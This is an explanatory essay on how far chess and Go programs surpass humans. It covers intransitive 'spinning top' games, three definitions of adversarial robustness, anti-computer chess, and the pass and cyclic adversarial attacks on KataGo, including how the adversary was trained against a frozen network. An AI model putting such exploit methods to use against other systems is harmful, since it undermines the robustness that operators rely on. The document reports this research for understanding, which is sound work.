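Go and chess are less circular than rock-paper-scissors, or players would have no reason to practise. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that such games are shaped like a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of loops at that skill level. The top is widest somewhere below the middle of serious play, where many different styles beat one another in circles, and it narrows towards perfect play.

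Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the wide part is extremely wide. In the early moves of a game, while either side can still win, two programs can use their moves as a code to signal which strategy each is following, then play to the result that a table sets for that pair. A code of *n* bits allows 2ⁿ strategies, and the table can contain any pattern of results, including one loop through all of them. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies, and Go has a loop of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. These strategies are very weak, and no human would play them. The narrowing at the top is a hypothesis, which the researchers support with data from nine games.

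Wang and colleagues consider their result a problem for this hypothesis, because KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play and is still part of a loop. One possible reply is that KataGo is further from perfect play than its victories suggest and hasn't reached the narrow part. But in the mathematical model that Czarnecki and colleagues use, strategies lie in layers, and loops occur only within a layer because everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. KataGo, its adversary and the novice who beats the adversary would all have to share a layer, which would make the layers a poor guide to who is good at Go.

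A standard remedy for loops is to train against a collection of opponents, including old versions of the program. With rock, paper and scissors all in the collection, no single throw does well, so the program has to learn to mix them. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that, in their layered model, this training keeps making progress if the collection has at least as many strategies as the lowest layer it occupies. A loop has to fit inside one layer, so some layers of Go contain at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The theorem helps explain why larger and more varied collections work better, but no real training run that starts from weak play could use a collection large enough to meet its condition.

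There is also some evidence of loops in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. *JiangJun* (2023) examined versions of a xiangqi program saved during self-play and calculated how often a perfect player would choose each one. If each version were simply better than the last, the player would always choose the newest. Instead, the choices were spread almost evenly, as they are in rock-paper-scissors, though this pattern could also arise if the versions were all about equally strong. With a training method designed to deal with loops, the player would choose the newest version most of the time.

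### Three definitions of robustness

A robust machine performs well even in bad cases, but definitions of robustness differ on how bad the cases can be and how well the machine must perform. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) give three definitions for Go programs, which they think could also apply to other kinds of AI system.

Human robustness means, roughly, that the machine's worst performance is better than average human performance. The precise definition uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about a game and can hand any of the machine's decisions to a human of ordinary skill. The machine is human-robust if the observer can never find a moment when the human would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result.

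In this definition, an observer chooses the moment when the human takes over because the human might not know when the machine is about to go wrong. The human's choice has to be intentional because people are sometimes right by accident. Some Go beginners, for instance, rush to capture stones that the opponent can no longer save, which wastes moves but may happen to block an attack. "Ordinary skill" is a term from patent law, and substituting amateurs or world champions would give a weaker or stronger test. The definition also applies only to a stated set of opponents. Otherwise no machine could pass, because an imaginary all-powerful opponent could beat every machine but resign whenever a human took over.

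Human robustness is close to Yudkowsky's condition for an efficient machine, which rules out any choice that humans can recognize as a mistake, but it covers only mistakes that matter. In Go, Tseng and colleagues count only interventions that would change who wins.

Training-compute robustness is the amount of computation needed to train a program that beats the machine. Whoever reports it has to say how often the attacker must win, and the attacker may use no more computation per move than the machine does. Researchers can only put an upper limit on it, because someone might later find an attack that needs less computation. If the attacker has to win half the games, the computation used to train the machine itself is always such a limit, since an equally good copy would win half. An attack's training computation is therefore naturally expressed as a share of the machine's own. By the estimates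 of Tseng and colleagues, the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues first attacked took about 21,700 GPU-days to train. The adversary took about 2,200, or 10% of that.

Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a machine's results against an attacker improve as its search grows. For comparison, testers can measure how much extra search helps the machine against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If it helps much less against the attacker, the machine is failing to correct its own mistakes.

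The same machine can be robust by one definition but not by another. Tseng and colleagues found attacks that stopped working fairly quickly as the machine searched more, which is a good sign for inference-compute robustness. But the attacks took little compute to train, and they depended on blunders that an amateur would have avoided.

### What a claim of dominance has to state

Calling a machine dominant under adversarial play means claiming that people tried to exploit it and failed. How much their failure shows depends on what they had to work with. As in ordinary play, the claim needs to specify the version of the machine and how much it searches, but four other conditions matter.

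One factor is how much access the attacker has to the machine. With black-box access, he can only play against it. With grey-box access, he can also give its network any position and see the output, but he can't inspect the numbers inside. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues trained their adversaries this way, which is realistic for any program that people can run on their own computers. With white-box access, he has the whole network and can copy it, so he can win half his games without any training. A method found with grey-box access to one program can also work against another that the attacker can only play. Pelrine used such a method, which came from a related program, to beat a bot on a public server.

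The number of practice games can completely change how strong a machine appears. Pelrine later tried to reproduce, by hand, two attacks on a newer KataGo network. One took him more than 20 attempts, and the other worked on the third. If the longer series had been an official match, the machine would have won by about 20 games to 1, and spectators would reasonably have called it dominant. Yet Pelrine's one win was evidence of a weakness that a player might learn to exploit repeatedly. A champion who gets five games against an unfamiliar machine has almost no chance of learning whether it has such a weakness.

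A claim should also distinguish computer help in finding an exploit from computer help in using it. Pelrine's wins show that a person can carry out the attack unaided. But he learned it from a program's games, so his wins don't show that people would have discovered it unaided, and KataGo's years of public use suggest that discovering it that way is hard. A machine might therefore dominate people who have only their own ideas but lose regularly to people who have studied an adversarial policy.

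Finally, the claim has to state whether the machine may change during the test. Wang and colleagues attacked a fixed version of KataGo, much as people usually play against a program that its developers have finished training and released. This is harsher than the test a human champion faces, because a person who falls for a trick in the first game can prepare for it before the second. Tseng and colleagues suggest that future defences could update a machine while its attackers are still learning to beat it. Allowing such updates would make the test more like a contest between two people, but developers who chose the updates would share the credit for a win.

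## How did chess programs reach the top of these scales?

Chess programs took almost forty years to go from the level of an average club player to beating every human. In 1967 Mac Hack VI, written by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt, became the first program to win a game in a human tournament, against an opponent rated 1510. By the end of 1968 it was rated 1529, close to the average for the US Chess Federation, so it was par-human among the federation's members. That same year David Levy, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), bet that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time, 3½–1½.

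Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and beat them all. Kasparov (2010) recalls that he got into trouble in one game and escaped by offering a sacrifice that the machine should have refused. Three years later Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, became the first program to beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in a tournament. In 1989 it lost both games of a match with Kasparov but beat Levy 4–0. People won all six Harvard Cups, a series of team events against programs, but their share of the points fell from 84% in 1989 to 65% in 1995.

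The matches that followed cover the crossing itself. Scores give the human side first.

| Year | Humans | Programs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 |
| 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ |
| 2002 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| 2003 | Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| 2004 | Ponomariov, Topalov, Karjakin | Hydra, Fritz, Deep Junior | 3½–8½ |
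| 2005 | Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ |
| 2005 | Ponomariov, Khalifman, Kasimdzhanov | Hydra, Fritz, Junior | 4–8 |
| 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 |

The year 1997 is a poor date for when chess programs overtook the best humans. Deep Blue won its match that year by one point, and it was a specialized machine that examined about 200 million positions a second. The programs of 2002 and 2003 ran on computers anyone could buy, and they only drew with the best humans. From 2004 on, the programs won every match in the table.

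Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz on 21 November 2005, in the second of the two team events. This is the last known human win against a leading program under normal tournament conditions. (The Algorithmic Bridge also gives 2005 as the last time a grandmaster dared to challenge a machine, but Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, did so a year later.)

The terms of some of these matches came much closer to testing adversarial play than others. In 1997 Kasparov had no access to Deep Blue's recent games, while IBM's team could study hundreds of his and modify the program between games. In 2002, by contrast, Deep Fritz's developers froze the program in advance and gave Kramnik a copy, so he could practise against it for months. He won two games by exploiting its weaknesses, then lost one to a blunder and another after an unsound attack.

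Kramnik also received a copy of the program before the 2006 match, and he played cautious anti-computer chess in the first five games. He drew four of them and lost the other by overlooking a checkmate in one move. He needed a win in the last game, so he attacked, and he lost badly. In 2002 he had won two games by deliberately exploiting the program's weaknesses, but he won none that way in 2006.

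### How anti-computer play worked

Chess programs of that period searched a certain number of moves ahead and scored the positions they reached. The scoring rule, called an evaluation function, mostly added up the values of the pieces, with adjustments for features such as king safety.

Suppose a program looks ten plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), and its opponent has a plan that will succeed in sixteen plies. Nothing bad happens in any line the program examines, so it gives about the same score to moves that stop the plan and moves that allow it. By the time the damage is ten plies away, it may be too late to prevent. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and chess champion, named this the horizon effect in 1973.

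Players had three main ways to take advantage of it:

- **Closing the position.** When the pawns block each other, the two sides can manoeuvre for a long time without capturing anything. The program's skill at calculating captures and threats then matters less.
- **Making long plans.** The player avoids risks and builds up a small, lasting advantage, such as a pawn that will become dangerous once most of the pieces are gone. Keeping pieces on the board in the meantime helps, because the program has more moves to examine at each step and can't look as far ahead.
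- **Leaving known openings.** Programs took their first moves from an opening book, a stored collection of good moves. A strange early move forces the program to think for itself at a stage when the consequences are hardest to calculate.

The third method had a poor record. Kasparov tried it in 1997 with the Mieses Opening, in which White begins by moving the queen's pawn a single square. His unusual openings backfired, and he later wrote that playing against the computer's style had also meant playing against his own. A player who avoids normal moves gives up some strength, so the method works only if the machine loses more.

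A game by Jon Edwards, an American correspondence player, illustrates the horizon effect. Correspondence players have days for each move and may use engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a game against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas that followed a 2014 opening manual for twenty moves. The manual then had White castle, and the engines of the time rated this highly because White stayed a pawn ahead. But castling led to an ending in which Black could permanently block the dark squares, which made the extra pawn worthless.

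Edwards instead moved his rook to b5, which led to an ending with rooks in place of queens that he had worked out was winning. He won on move 77. The win was far too many moves away for the engines to calculate, but a person could understand why the queen ending was blocked and the rook ending wasn't.

Faster computers weakened such methods by letting programs search further ahead, and Kramnik's results in 2006 suggest that the methods were already much less effective by then. The larger change came from neural networks. Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, came out in 2018 and evaluates positions with a network trained by self-play. Stockfish added a network of its own in 2020. A network can learn that a certain kind of position tends to lose eventually, so the program can give that position a low score and react to a long plan even when the loss is far beyond anything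 the search reaches.

*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) compares versions of Stockfish on positions from the match that Stockfish 8 lost to AlphaZero. In one position, the newer Stockfish identifies the older version's move as a crucial mistake.

### Does human help still add anything?

After his loss to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted advanced chess, in which each player has an engine's help. Freestyle chess, which began with a tournament in 2004, also allowed teams and any kind of consultation. The best chess players were not always the best at working with engines. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, one group of amateurs made up for their weaker chess with their skill at using engines. The advantage of human-engine teams over engines alone didn't last. Branwen concluded that by the end of 2015 the best teams were mostly drawing with the best engines.

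Correspondence chess provides a much longer record. The Correspondence Chess League of America, or CCLA, has published the results of the first 32 world championship finals, seven of which appear here:

| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54% |
| 21st | 2005–08 | 105 | 72 | 69% |
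| 26th | 2010–15 | 136 | 112 | 82% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 88% |

The fall at the end of the table is mostly due to one player. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* reports that he lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final. Of the 120 games he didn't play in, 116 (97%) were draws. Edwards won that final on tie-break with two wins and fourteen draws, and he says one of the wins came from a clerical error.

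The next final was similar, with 55 draws by late November 2023, according to Uski (2023), in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*. Nine wins appeared a month later, but only because a finalist, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, had died and his opponents received the points.

Edwards doesn't accept that the best computer simply won his final. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he says he found the new opening moves and long manoeuvres himself and used engines to check them. His game against Sergey Osipov is the most interesting evidence for this. Edwards spent some forty moves shuffling his pieces behind fixed pawns to induce Black to advance a pawn to b5. He believed he could force it one square further too, but not before reaching fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, when a player can claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn.

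The draw rates could mean that programs are efficient, in the sense that human advice no longer improves their results, but draws could also become more common simply because chess is a draw with good play. If so, a player can make many small mistakes without losing. A human who corrected some of an engine's small mistakes would improve its play, but the game would still end in a draw.

Evidence suggests that chess is a draw with good play, although nobody has proved it, and *The future of chess* still lists the question as open. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) points out that the great majority of games between engines are draws. Draws have also become more common among people playing without engines as their play has improved. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match were decisive, compared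 with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches.

The correspondence finals also lack a control group. Every finalist is a person with an engine, so the results can't show how an engine would have done alone. A better experiment would compare an engine playing alone with the same engine advised by someone like Edwards. The games would start from positions where one side is close to winning, so that a small improvement could change the result.

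The existing evidence does support the narrower conclusion that human advice now almost never changes the result of a game played from the normal starting position with days to think. That roughly satisfies Branwen's test for "ultrahuman", but not Yudkowsky's stricter requirement that there be no recognizable mistakes.

### How far ahead are the engines?

Jacobs puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above Carlsen's peak, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules of the game*. Carlsen still led the human rankings in September 2026, according to Kommersant's *Кошмарный слон*. Before the world championship match that November, the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, was ranked fourth with a rating of 2782, and the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, was 26th with 2710, according to Kommersant's *Без сомнений в узбеке*.

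The gap of nearly 800 points is only a rough measure of the difference in strength, because engines and humans play in separate rating pools. Engines also draw with one another so often that a real improvement in play may add few rating points.

Ratings differ even between lists of engines. *Leela Chess Zero vs Stockfish* gives these two programs ratings of 3623 and 3639 in one season of a major engine championship, a difference of 16 points. In the April 2026 list quoted earlier, they were 208 points apart. The versions, hardware and time limits presumably differed, so an engine's rating means little without the name of the list.

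Handicap games measure the margin more directly because they make the contest close again. The engine starts without one of its pieces, which chess players call giving odds. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 after it gave him a knight. Since then the developers of Leela have trained networks especially for such games, and their results are much better:

| Date | Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's result |
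|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight (before the special network) | David Navara | Fast | Lost 3–7 |
| After March 2024 | Knight | Awonder Liang | Fast | Won 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Lost 3½–4½ |
| February–December 2025 | Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| November 2025 | Rook | Field with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
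| March 2026 | Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second | Lost 14–20 |

The first three results come from VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. Benjamin's match was probably less close than the score suggests, since he agreed to repeat moves for a draw in several games where he was ahead. Leela also had a second handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) explains that a limit on the program's search made it move almost instantly, while Benjamin had an hour plus extra time for each move.

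The rook-odds results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which also estimates fair odds for slow games. A player rated about 2400 should score half the points with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 should do so with an extra knight. The knight estimate rests on much less evidence, but a strong grandmaster who needs an extra knight to break even is very far behind the program.

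The margin depends heavily on the speed of play. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating (the rating at which its results would be as expected) was 2909 in fast games and 2321 in slow ones. The Jerusalem article estimates the difference at about 600 points, compared with the usual 500, and attributes it to the speed of play. But the opponents differed too. The weaker players in the slow event often accepted early draws, and against titled players alone Leela's performance rating was 2417. That reduces the difference to 492 points, which is about what one would expect if the odds had no special effect.

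Odds games also measure something slightly different from strength at chess, because they depend on how well the machine exploits its opponent's weaknesses. A perfect opponent would presumably win every game with an extra rook. Leela can still win or draw because people make mistakes, and its developers have tuned it to keep the board complicated until they do. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with a move accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with an accuracy above 90%.

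### Can people still exploit a chess engine?

People still try anti-computer methods in odds games, where they have a realistic chance of winning. Benjamin was well suited to test them because he had been the top scorer in the last three Harvard Cups. He won his first two games against Leela by the traditional method of reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns. He couldn't get such positions in the next two games and drew both.

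Other opponents have had the opposite experience. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that in the queen-for-knight games, Leela itself often played for closed positions, because the human then had trouble winning without giving material back. Another player did best against the knight-odds version by choosing sharp, open lines and finding out through trial and error which ones it handled badly. But Anthony Wirig failed to win even one of 169 fast games with an extra knight, Vincent Lejeune reports in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

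All of these players started with extra material. Their games show that people can find an engine's weak spots, but even the best-prepared opponents need a large head start to exploit them.

Engines still misjudge some positions. The best known are fortresses, where the stronger side can't break the weaker side's defence, however much extra material it has. The engine reports a winning advantage because the extra material remains in every line it examines. Looking further ahead may not help, because nothing changes. *Diversifying AI* (2023) collects several fortresses, along with other positions that are hard for engines. In one of these, Black has many ways to delay checkmate, and a person can see at once that none of them prevents it.

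Other difficult positions only take longer to solve. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed position in which White can force checkmate. After searching to a nominal depth of 30 plies, the engine rated Black ahead by the equivalent of nearly three pawns. In a corrected version of the puzzle, the checkmate is 30 plies away, but Stockfish had to search to a depth of 37 to find the winning move. The delay comes from the shortcuts the engine uses to concentrate on promising moves.

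Researchers can also find errors automatically. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested Leela on pairs of positions that should logically get matching evaluations, such as a position and its mirror image, and found cases where the evaluations differed. A player can use such an error only if he can reach the position in a game and the error works in his favour.

Misjudged positions do come up in real games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but drew by building a fortress. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its advantage at 7, when an advantage of 3 normally means a better than 99% chance of winning. Its evaluation stayed above 3 for over a hundred moves.

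A human could make only limited use of this weakness. They would have to reach a fortress from a bad position, against an opponent that almost never misses a tactic, and would gain only a draw. In another game from the same paper, Stockfish misjudged a position and went on to lose, but its opponent was again Leela. A person would have to play at roughly Leela's level to get that far.

A person's most plausible way to succeed against a chess engine is to draw. In the 33rd correspondence final, one game was drawn after 15 moves because White's bishop and Black's queen kept repeating the same moves. A human could memorize lines like that and hope the engine doesn't avoid them. Chess engines are therefore dominant in the sense that people can't beat them, which is a little weaker than winning every game.

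The best evidence for this comes from correspondence chess, where people have spent years looking for positions that engines misjudge. Players use engines themselves, have days for each move, and compete for a title. Edwards won games by finding such positions as recently as 2017. Five years later, the finalists won only four of 120 games, excluding the games of one player who lost 13. Their opponents also had days to think, so the result may not apply to an engine that moves in a second on a phone.

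KataGo too seemed secure until researchers trained a program specifically to beat it, which is a reason for some caution about chess engines. Chess has no equally well-known attack of that kind, and its engines have faced more varied opponents than a program that trains only against itself. Stockfish and Leela search and evaluate positions differently and meet regularly in tournaments, so a weakness in one has a good chance of making it lose games to the other, which gives its developers a reason to fix it.

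## How can people beat Go programs that beat professionals?

Go programs took about 30 years to cross the range of human ability, compared with 49 for chess programs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* suggests that Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987, although the early evidence is poor. It dates superhuman play to May 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Lee later called such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated", according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023).

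Both matches were ordinary play. Lee and Ke played eight games in total against the program, so they had very little chance to find a weakness specific to it, let alone practise exploiting one.

### How many visits make KataGo superhuman?

Wang and colleagues used games between programs to estimate KataGo's rating at about 3063 with 8 visits a move and 4500 with 512. They also found that each doubling of visits raises the rating by a roughly constant amount. Going from 8 to 512 takes six doublings, so each adds about 240 points. That puts KataGo at about 3780 with 64 visits and 4020 with 128. The best human had a rating of 3845, so the threshold for superhuman play is around 128 visits.

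Online rankings provide a separate check on KataGo's strength without search. Three bots running a slightly older version of its network ranked between 31st and 35th on KGS, a public Go server, among people who were in Europe's top hundred. Wang and colleagues warn that people take online games less seriously than tournaments and that some may cheat by using programs. They add that people can play the same bot repeatedly and adjust to it, so the bots' ranks already reflect a little adversarial play.

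Such estimates can be very uncertain when a program has played few known opponents. Timbers and colleagues had used a similar attack against a copy of AlphaZero, winning 90% of games when the copy didn't search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Nobody had tested that copy against people or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength from two older Go programs and from AlphaGo's match with Lee. Comparison with one of the older programs gave the copy a rating of 3174, around the world's top 300. Comparison with the other gave a rating between 3419 and 3813. The AlphaGo comparison suggested the copy was slightly stronger than Lee, so the copy may or may not have been superhuman.

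KataGo at 4,096 visits, the setting that matters most below, would still be rated above the best human if its estimated rating were 600 points too high. Going from 512 visits to 4,096 takes three doublings. Even if each doubling adds only 150 points, about what the researchers assume at high visit counts, KataGo's rating would be about 4950, some 1,100 points above the best human.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

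Wang and colleagues trained their adversary by what they call victim-play, in which it plays against a frozen KataGo instead of against itself. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would have made it start to imitate KataGo.

The researchers also changed the search. A normal Go program looks ahead using its own network to suggest moves for both players. The adversary uses its own network for its own moves but KataGo's network for KataGo's replies. Its search can therefore show when KataGo is likely to make the replies that a dubious plan needs to succeed.

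This model of KataGo is slightly wrong because it leaves out KataGo's search. The researchers also built a version that repeats KataGo's search at every simulated reply, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. This version was impractical against a KataGo that used thousands of visits, and the version without the search turned out to be good enough.

The adversary started with a random network, which loses almost every game to a strong opponent and so has few successes to learn from. The researchers therefore trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, whose whole training history is public. When the adversary won more than half its games, it faced a stronger version. The longer of the two main training runs had 28 stages. The first eleven used KataGo without search, and the rest gradually raised the search to 131,072 visits.

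### The pass attack

The first successful adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo.

The adversarial program secures one corner of the board and lets KataGo take the rest. It then places a few stones in KataGo's area, where a human would consider them lost, and passes. KataGo passes too, and two passes in a row end the game.

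Two people would now agree that the stray stones were lost, remove them and give KataGo an enormous win. But the researchers used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computers. These rules remove stray stones only from territory that would stay safe even if its owner passed on every turn. They also award an empty area to a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. Because of the stray stones, most of KataGo's empty area counted for neither side, while the adversary's corner counted in full. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's average forecast after its last move was a win by 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

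According to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), many Go players were unimpressed by the first draft of the paper. Some dismissed it because the attack seemed to depend on quirks of one set of rules. Others suspected KataGo had passed to be polite, as a human would in a game that was obviously over.

KataGo has optional settings for playing in a more human way, but the researchers had switched them off, so politeness doesn't explain its losses. It lost under rules that it had trained on and was configured to use. The objection about the rules is stronger. Gleave and colleagues reply that KataGo has no built-in representation of how humans play, so its safety under human rules is largely luck. But they concede that the flaw may have survived for years because it doesn't affect human games.

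A simpler reason not to count this as a defeat for a superhuman program is that the attack worked only when KataGo used little or no search. At 8 visits the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and by 32 visits it could no longer exploit KataGo. When KataGo used no search, even a program that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White.

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when every remaining legal move was inside its own secure territory. The patched version played about as well as the original, and the pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. They then repeated the training procedure against the patched KataGo.

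### The cyclic attack

The second adversary beat KataGo without exploiting the scoring rules. Understanding how it won requires knowing how capturing works in Go.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a group that loses its last liberty comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it and can't legally fill either one first.

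The diagram shows the end of a simplified cyclic attack. X is KataGo, O is the attacker, and dots are empty points.

```
. O O O O O O O .
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X O . O . O X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X X X X X X X .
. O O O O O O O .
```

The inner O group has two enclosed points, so it is safe. The ring of X stones around it has one liberty left, at the gap on the right. If O plays there, O captures all twenty X stones.

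A beginner could see the danger to the ring long before this point. Kellin Pelrine's win against KataGo at 100,000 visits, in which he played White, shows how the position can arise in a real game:

1. **By move 36**, Pelrine has a small group in the upper right, in an area where KataGo can surround it.
2. **By move 95**, KataGo's stones run most of the way around that group. Pelrine has arranged the position so that KataGo's best move is to complete the ring.
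3. **By move 122**, Pelrine's outer stones surround the ring. He now has to capture it before KataGo reacts.
4. **At move 210**, none of KataGo's stones in that part of the board can escape, and KataGo resigns.

KataGo's mistake is playing elsewhere when it still has time to save the ring, not completing the ring in the first place. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post that gives a recipe for the attack, describes the program's moves at this stage as small and slack, like the ones AlphaGo played when it was far ahead. The attacker can often ignore these moves, but he needs enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game.

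KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture.

The trained adversary plays the same way, always with 600 visits a move. Its results against KataGo were as follows:

| KataGo's search | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
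| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

The games against the original version matter because the patch created a weakness. In some Go standoffs, whoever moves first loses stones, and a program that isn't allowed to pass can be forced to move first. One adversary from a side experiment beat the patched version by setting up such standoffs, but it lost to the original KataGo. The cyclic adversary beats both versions, so it can't be relying on the patch.

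The adversary gives up nearly everything else on the board for the ring, so its games are rarely close. *Cyclic attack*, a page of game records from the project, lists ten games at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, which they put at 15,881 GPU-days or more. (The 10% given earlier uses a later, higher estimate for KataGo.) A version saved at 7.6% of KataGo's training computation won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but games against an opponent that searches deeply take a lot of computation to produce.

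### Why more search doesn't save KataGo

The adversary wins less often as KataGo searches more, and unlimited search would in principle remove every mistake. To test how much a realistic amount of search helps, Pelrine picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each the last point at which it could still have won. KataGo found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

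An adversary can respond by setting deeper traps. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of these lower-search losses with 25 games that KataGo lost to the fully trained adversary at 10 million visits. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win in the lower-search games and 8.4 moves after it in the others. A capture that is more moves away is harder for a search to reach.

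When given a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost at 1 million visits. Even 10 million visits take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, so nobody could use that much search as a defence in a normal game.

The 72% win rate at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Even 58% would show that KataGo is vulnerable at that setting, because no human would win nearly that often against it in ordinary play.

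### The adversary loses to beginners

By the Elo formula, a score of 95.7% would put the adversary about 540 points above KataGo at 4,096 visits, which would make it by far the strongest Go player in the world.

The cyclic adversary plays like a novice. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a beginner at Go, won both his games against it, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and both his games against the pass adversary, by more than 250 points each. The researchers also put the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan, so 17 kyu is 25 ranks below the top.

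These losses complete the loop described earlier, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs who would have no chance against a professional beat the adversary.

The games against humans were unfair to the adversary because it still predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network, which is a bad model of a beginner. The adversary's skill is very specific to the opponent it trained on, and it does poorly even against some older versions of KataGo, so the researchers doubt that a better model would have helped much.

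### Pelrine's games

A person can carry out the attack without a computer's help, as Pelrine did. He was a very good player but not a professional. The LessWrong post puts his strength at around 6 dan amateur, roughly comparable to an International Master in chess.

His 14 wins in 15 games came against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot that an independent user ran on KGS. It was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest bot available there at the time. According to FAR AI, the attack succeeded even in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat the bot after giving it handicaps of three and five stones, before he gave it nine.

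The nine-stone game shows how badly the program misjudges these positions. At move 141 Pelrine had surrounded the ring, but his stones had many weaknesses. The program could easily have made its group safe or captured some of the stones around it. It did neither, and resigned at move 227.

Against Leela Zero, another leading Go program, Pelrine won 6 of 9 games at 4,096 visits, and he also beat it at 100,000 visits. Nine games are too few to measure his win rate precisely, but they are enough to rule out that he got lucky against a stronger opponent, since even one win would be a good result for a top professional.

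Other people soon learned the method. The Go teacher Nick Sibicky demonstrated it in a video in April 2023, and players have used it against several other programs.

### Do other Go programs have the same weakness?

The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, with both programs set to superhuman strength. It was at a disadvantage in these games because it was still predicting KataGo's moves.

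These scores are very high for a player of novice strength, even though they look low. In a comment under the LessWrong post, one of the researchers points out that someone who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked human would be among the best 250 players in the world. The adversary achieved its scores against programs stronger than any human, yet the researcher, a weak amateur, could beat the adversary himself.

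Pelrine won most of his games against Leela Zero with the general plan, whereas the adversary had adapted to KataGo's particular habits. His results suggest that Leela Zero shares KataGo's weakness almost fully. *Vision transformer*, another page from the project, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable to cyclic attacks.

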